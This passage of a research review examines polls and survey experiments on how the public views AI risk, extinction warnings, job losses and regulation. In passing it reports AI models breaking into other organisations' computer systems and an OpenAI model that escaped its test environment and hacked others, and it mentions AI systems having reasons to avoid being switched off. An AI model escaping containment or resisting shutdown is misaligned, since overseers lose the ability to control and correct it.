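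In the same poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The title's "terrified" goes too far, since "moderate" had no number attached and could mean 2% to one person and 30% to another. If the 17% meant their answer literally, their P(doom) is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's and far above that of most AI researchers. Some of them probably just wanted to express their dislike of AI.

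### Three more polls from September

Quinnipiac University in Connecticut published its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. In the poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In their day-to-day lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none.

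Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. Support for a rule often drops when the question mentions a drawback, so this is a strong result. But the drawback here is vague, and Quinnipiac didn't ask whether people would accept a cancer drug arriving five years later, which is closer to the trade-off in the economic models. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that even among people who expect AI's effects to be very positive, 43% think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

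The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation.

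CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

Few people trust AI leaders, yet half believe their warnings, much as people often believe a salesman who criticises his own product even if they ignore his praise for it. Low trust may also increase support for rules. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues analysed a 2023 American survey. People who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who saw more risk or trusted the government were more likely to want AI development slowed or advanced systems banned. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether losing trust in a company changes anyone's mind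 about regulation.

### How much people expect from medicine and science

Americans are more hopeful about medicine than about most other uses of AI, but they are still divided. The table shows results from the Quinnipiac University Poll's previous AI survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March and asked separately about three areas of life.

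| Area | More good than harm | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 43% | 45% |
| Day-to-day life | 34% | 55% |
| Education | 27% | 64% |

Public opinion is slightly more favorable to AI in science. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about 45% expected AI in science to make life better and 35% expected it to make life worse. Two-thirds agreed that it would let humanity "push beyond its current limits", but about 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes.

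In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of respondents said AI companies are trying to achieve scientific and medical advances. But 78% said the companies are trying to replace human workers, and 78% said they are trying to gain power for themselves, so many people evidently believe the companies have both kinds of aim. Because the question was about aims, the 71% may include people who doubt that the cures will ever arrive.

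Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine an AI tool that had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even so, 81% wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, while 14% chose a human alone and only 3% the AI alone. Women in the Swedish breast-cancer trial got a similar combination of AI and human reading. A company that promised to remove the radiologist would have a much harder time with patients, however good its results.

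### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Coxon's and Amodei's warnings came between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, but the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life hardly changed, from 55% to 53%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The March poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the change between them has a margin of nearly five points, so the warnings could have persuaded one adult in 30 without a detectable change in the results. The question is also about daily life, and someone who came to fear extinction in September might still expect AI to help with their emails.

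The big change came earlier, before the September warnings. The share who expected more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, which is too large a rise to be due to chance.

Longer series show similar results. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

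| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT spread and the first widely reported extinction warnings appeared during that time, so Pew's figures can't separate their effects. The total then stayed where it was through years of further warnings.

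Opinion has shifted within groups even though the total is flat. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Democrats and Republicans have also moved in opposite directions, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. A warning that frightened Democrats and annoyed Republicans could therefore leave the average unchanged.

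The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%.

None of those questions mentions extinction. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table combines people who said they were "very" or "somewhat" concerned.

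| April 2023 | November 2023 | Nov.–Dec. 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 43% | 36% | 37% | 43% |

The first figure, from April (YouGov, 2023), comes from an unusually large sample of 20,810 adults. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction the following month, and when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, concern was three points lower. MarketingProfs reported that it had fallen another seven points by the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) then found it rising again. So the most famous warning did not produce a lasting rise in concern. It may have produced a brief one over the summer, and the April figure may already have been high because the open letter calling for a six-month pause had just been in the news.

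The series ends more than a year before the September 2026 warnings, and the autumn polls about survival have no summer figures to compare them with. These polls therefore can't show how much the warnings changed people's fear of extinction. Experiments that randomly assign people to see different messages are a better way to find out.

### Jobs and misuse compared with extinction

Expectations of job losses have risen more clearly than fear of extinction. In Pew's surveys, the share who think AI will lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in one year, and Quinnipiac's rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. Three organisations asked different questions and found the same trend, so it is probably real.

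People worry less about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. This is consistent with the 70% who expect fewer jobs only if the losses fall on a minority of workers or on people who haven't started work yet. Losses among people who haven't started work might help explain why young adults have become so gloomy.

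Misuse also worries more people than rogue AI does. When Quinnipiac made people choose in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse could include anything from a fake video to an engineered plague, so the majority were not necessarily thinking of small or present harms.

In an undated YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 41% about a technology ending the human race.

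### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI range from about a quarter to about three-quarters, and two further polls help explain why. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) covers a YouGov survey of registered voters from August 2023. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026.

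| Poll | View of the respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WIOD, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 43% |
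| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Some of the differences could come from the dates or the samples, but wording probably explains most of them. Almost anything "could potentially" happen, and a person with a P(doom) of 2% can reasonably be very concerned and still tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. The 73% and the 27% don't contradict each other, and neither measures the public's average P(doom).

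Naming a danger also prompts people to worry about it. In April 2023, YouGov asked about other causes of extinction too, and at least four of them worried more people than AI did. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people picked up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

The number of answer choices also matters. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% say so. Quinnipiac offers only more harm or more good, and most people in the middle seem to choose harm. This may be why 39% see more harm in Gallup's latest poll and 53% in Quinnipiac's, although Gallup asks about society and Quinnipiac about daily life.

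Support for stopping AI development also depends on the alternatives offered. When Politico's poll offered only two, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose continued development. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Together, about three-quarters want development to be slower than it is today, and many of them will accept a pause if nothing milder is available. A politician who read only the Politico poll would overestimate the demand for a halt.

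Salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others, is harder to measure. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

The claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care" is too harsh, because someone who can't pay the rent can quickly fill two places with more immediate worries. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. If he is right, the low priority voters give the issue today is a poor guide to how they would react after a disaster.

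### Countries where optimism is more common

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In the median country of a 25-country Pew survey in 2025, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was 50% in the United States, about the same in Italy, and only 16% in South Korea.

Optimism about AI is highest in Asia. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban and better educated than the general population. The real gap may therefore be smaller, but the measured gap is too large for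 sampling to explain all of it.

Nobody knows exactly why the countries differ. People who have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived have good reason to expect that to continue, while office workers in rich countries may see more to lose. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a national priority. Neither survey asked about extinction, so respondents who are optimistic about AI products could still take that risk seriously.

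### Using AI while worrying about it

Americans are using AI more, even though many worry about it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. A fifth had asked AI for medical advice. According to Rutgers University, 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it.

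People can be seriously worried about AI and still use chatbots, because by giving them up they would lose something useful every day and do almost nothing to make AI safer. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to calm people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Knowledge may cause concern, or worried people may read more about AI.

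### The November 2026 elections

Voting takes little effort and can affect policy, so it should be a better test than giving up a chatbot. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but AI was not the main reason. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which sampled about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues combined, including health care and immigration. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also reported that living costs ranked well ahead of AI. But someone who fears losing a job to AI might well answer "the economy", so these polls probably understate AI's importance somewhat.

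Voters also had no obvious way to vote against AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead on handling the technology in a September New York Times/Siena poll. In the AP-NORC poll a few days later, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

Large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). That opposition is poor evidence of fear of the technology itself. When Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include any danger from AI, so we can't tell how many would have chosen one. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41%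 to 53% in a year, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders' *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

Analysts disagreed about how much AI had mattered in the 2026 midterms. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It thought campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly, though this could partly reflect the candidates each had backed in a good year for Democrats. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described AI as a newly prominent issue and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda.

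Both could be right, because an issue can influence politicians without deciding many votes. Suppose 6% of voters choose mainly on AI, and two-thirds of them prefer the candidate who promises stricter rules. If they would otherwise have split evenly, that candidate's lead grows by two points, which is enough to win a close race. Because 86% of the public favours independent safety standards, the promise also puts off few other voters.

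## Experiments on what warnings do to people's views

Polls can't easily show whether a warning changed anyone's mind, because people who heard it differ in many other ways from people who didn't. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned in June 2023, four weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The interviewers asked whether people had recently come across AI in the media and whether they feared it would become uncontrollable. If people who follow the news are more afraid, a statistical model of their answers can't show whether the news frightened them or frightened people read more of it.

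Like a drug trial, a survey experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who reads the warning, so that the groups start out much alike. Suppose 56% of 1,000 people who read the warning are worried, compared with 50% of 1,000 people who read nothing. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 4.4 points only one time in 20, so the warning is the likely cause of this 6-point gap.

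### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws people's attention away from present harms, as critics such as Timnit Gebru fear. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

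Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's about harms it causes today, and the third's about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ only in content. People then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

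The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
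| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people slightly more concerned about existential harm. The rise was 0.25 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. Ratings for present harms fell only once, in May, and rose slightly in the larger June experiment. They would be expected to fall if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

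The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three hypotheses would probably have passed the usual 5% test by luck.

It is less clear that the headlines raised anyone's P(doom). The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and someone can become surer that AI could end humanity without thinking it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact. All three experiments were run in the first half of 2024, long before AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems, so the same headlines might be more persuasive now.

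*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, goes too far in concluding from the result that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reads the result more narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individual people. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

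The narrower reading seems right, because attention is limited in a way that worry isn't. Somebody filling in a survey can give every danger a ten, but if a parliamentary committee with 20 days for hearings on AI spends five on extinction, it has only 15 left for everything else. Space on a newspaper's front page is also limited. Researchers could test this version of the argument by sending extinction warnings to some randomly chosen journalists or legislators' offices but not to others, and then counting what they all write about or hold hearings on.

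### Two months after a warning about jobs

Hoes and Gilardi didn't question the same people again later, so their experiments can't show how long the extra concern lasted. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, did question their participants again, although their warning was about jobs. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Three groups each read a different statement by an invented politician, who promised growth and new jobs, predicted fewer and worse jobs, or said that either could happen. In a fourth group, which read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows how the statements changed those shares, in percentage points.

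| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no clear change |

The warning made people want politicians to act, but it didn't make them more willing to do anything themselves. People who read about both benefits and risks also wanted more intervention, though the rise was smaller. They became less willing to sign, as did those who read only about the benefits. Stated willingness also overstated what people did, since about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign and only about 3% did.

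The statements mostly moved people who had believed the opposite. The pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists, and the optimistic one lowered demand for intervention only among pessimists. This may partly explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI, since a speech that moves its audience towards the middle does little to rally supporters.

When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups. If those participants were spread evenly over the four groups, chance could produce a gap of nearly five points between any two. An effect as large as the original 6.7 points would probably have been visible, but one half that size could have been missed. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also drawn people's attention to other matters.

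If the effects of warnings about extinction fade as quickly, that could help explain why American polls stayed flat through years of such warnings. But reading a message once is a weak test of this, because real warnings are repeated and come from people the public has heard of.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning might do more than five headlines. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

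About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

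The talk seemed to affect newcomers most.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had not heard of the arguments before. The fall among experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing might understand human values more easily. It is at least as likely that the experts already knew the arguments on both sides.

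This audience may have been unusually ready to agree, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Half the audience is also missing from the results. If none of those people changed their minds, the average rise across the whole room was about three points. The answers were also in wide ranges, so a change from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points.

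The more serious problem is the lack of a control group. The statistical tests make it very unlikely that the rises were pure chance, but they can't show whether the talk changed listeners' minds. After an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will kill everyone, a listener may tick a higher box because it seems to be the expected answer, even in an anonymous survey. It would have helped if the organisers had asked a random half of the audience for their estimates only before the talk and the other half only after it. Everyone could still have heard the talk without having to answer the same question twice.

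Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students in AI to read an extract from Stuart Russell's arguments about AI, an older essay on dangerous technologies, part of an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk. Their concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

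The experiment was far too small to confirm that experts don't change their views. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text. By the rule for drug trials given earlier, groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about one point on a five-point scale. Asking people both before and after makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed a shift of a quarter of a point, like the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

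Field's experts also had a different kind of expertise from those at Harvard. Many knew a lot about machine learning but were new to the arguments. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to avoid being switched off.

### Which danger, and who describes it

Warnings about extinction have done badly in campaigners' tests of which messages work best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by contacting their representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

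Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have never experienced anything like an AI takeover. The threat of nuclear war is a counterexample, since it frightened millions of people into campaigning. They reply that the campaigners had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of other cities.

The test measures which messages people prefer, not what effect the messages have. A message can lose every comparison and still change minds, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that extinction headlines do change them a little. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who worry about their jobs rarely see this as a political matter and think it is up to them to retrain. That fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that a warning about jobs did not lead to more signatures, and it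 gives reason to doubt that the most popular message would get the most people to act.

Communicators may not have to choose between warning about jobs and warning about extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ending with catastrophe. The consultancy says this sequence worked with conservative and liberal men and women. But it used focus groups without random assignment, so we don't know whether the order made any difference.

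Who gives a warning may matter less than its content. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good news, bad news or no news about AI's effect on the environment, and attributed the news to either a scientist or a journalist. The source clearly affected only one of many answers, about buying a fridge with AI. But the experiment didn't test sources who sell AI, so it can't show how people would respond to the same warning from Amodei or Altman.

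Brodeur and colleagues also asked people about buying AI products. Good news made people more interested in AI appliances and in paying for a chatbot. Bad news lowered their stated intention to use AI by about nine points on a 200-point scale, but had no clear effect on what they wanted to buy. This is some evidence against the idea that warnings drive customers away, but it doesn't suggest that warnings attract them. The bad news was about high electricity use, which is a very different worry from extinction and doesn't make a product sound powerful.

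Frightening pictures seem to add little. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an earlier experiment in which people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

### What people choose when safety competes with innovation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) randomised the policies instead of the warnings. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or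 international. Because these three features varied independently, they could measure how much each one affected support for a proposal.

People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features, where people leaned towards governments and international rules. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it could have been due to chance. People in the United States and China, the countries that lead in AI, were the only ones who didn't favour international rules.

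A gap of 12 points is clear but moderate, and much smaller than one might expect given that 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. When people have to weigh safety against something else they value, many choose the other thing at least sometimes.

People in the survey who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This does not show that warnings would raise support for strict rules, because the survey did not assign those beliefs at random. Cautious people may both fear AI and like safety rules, whatever they have heard about either. Everyone also read a balanced account of benefits and risks before choosing, so there was no comparison group that had not read one.

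### The missing experiment on investment

None of these experiments measured whether a warning about AI's dangers changes how much people want to invest in it, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Some come close. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, from Ontario's financial markets regulator, the OSC, describes a randomised trial in which Canadians decided how to invest a hypothetical $20,000. The trial compared advice from an AI with advice from a person, and did not involve warnings about AI. Gathergood, Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart (2025), in *Risk Disclosures and Investor Behavior Mechanisms*, registered a trial on a real trading website that varies the usual warnings that investments can lose value.

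Combining the two designs would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people to divide a sum of money between AI shares, a fund that follows the whole market and government bonds, after showing them one of five texts chosen at random:

1. nothing about AI
2. news of an impressive new model, with no mention of danger
3. a warning of extinction from the head of a frontier lab
4. the same warning from a professor with no stake in AI
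5. the lab head's warning together with a call for slower development.

If warnings work as advertisements, the third group should invest more in AI shares than the first, and perhaps as much as the second. If warnings frighten investors, the third and fourth groups should invest less. If investors care only about what governments and labs do next, the fifth group should be the only one of those that read a warning to invest less. Asking all participants how capable they think AI is would help explain their choices.

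If the share of money that people put into AI typically varies by 25 percentage points from one person to the next, detecting a difference of three points would take about 1,100 people in each group, or 5,500 in all. That is about half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The answers would be more believable if participants invested real money instead of a hypothetical $20,000. Professionals who manage large funds would be harder to recruit than volunteers for an online survey, but their decisions move share prices far more.
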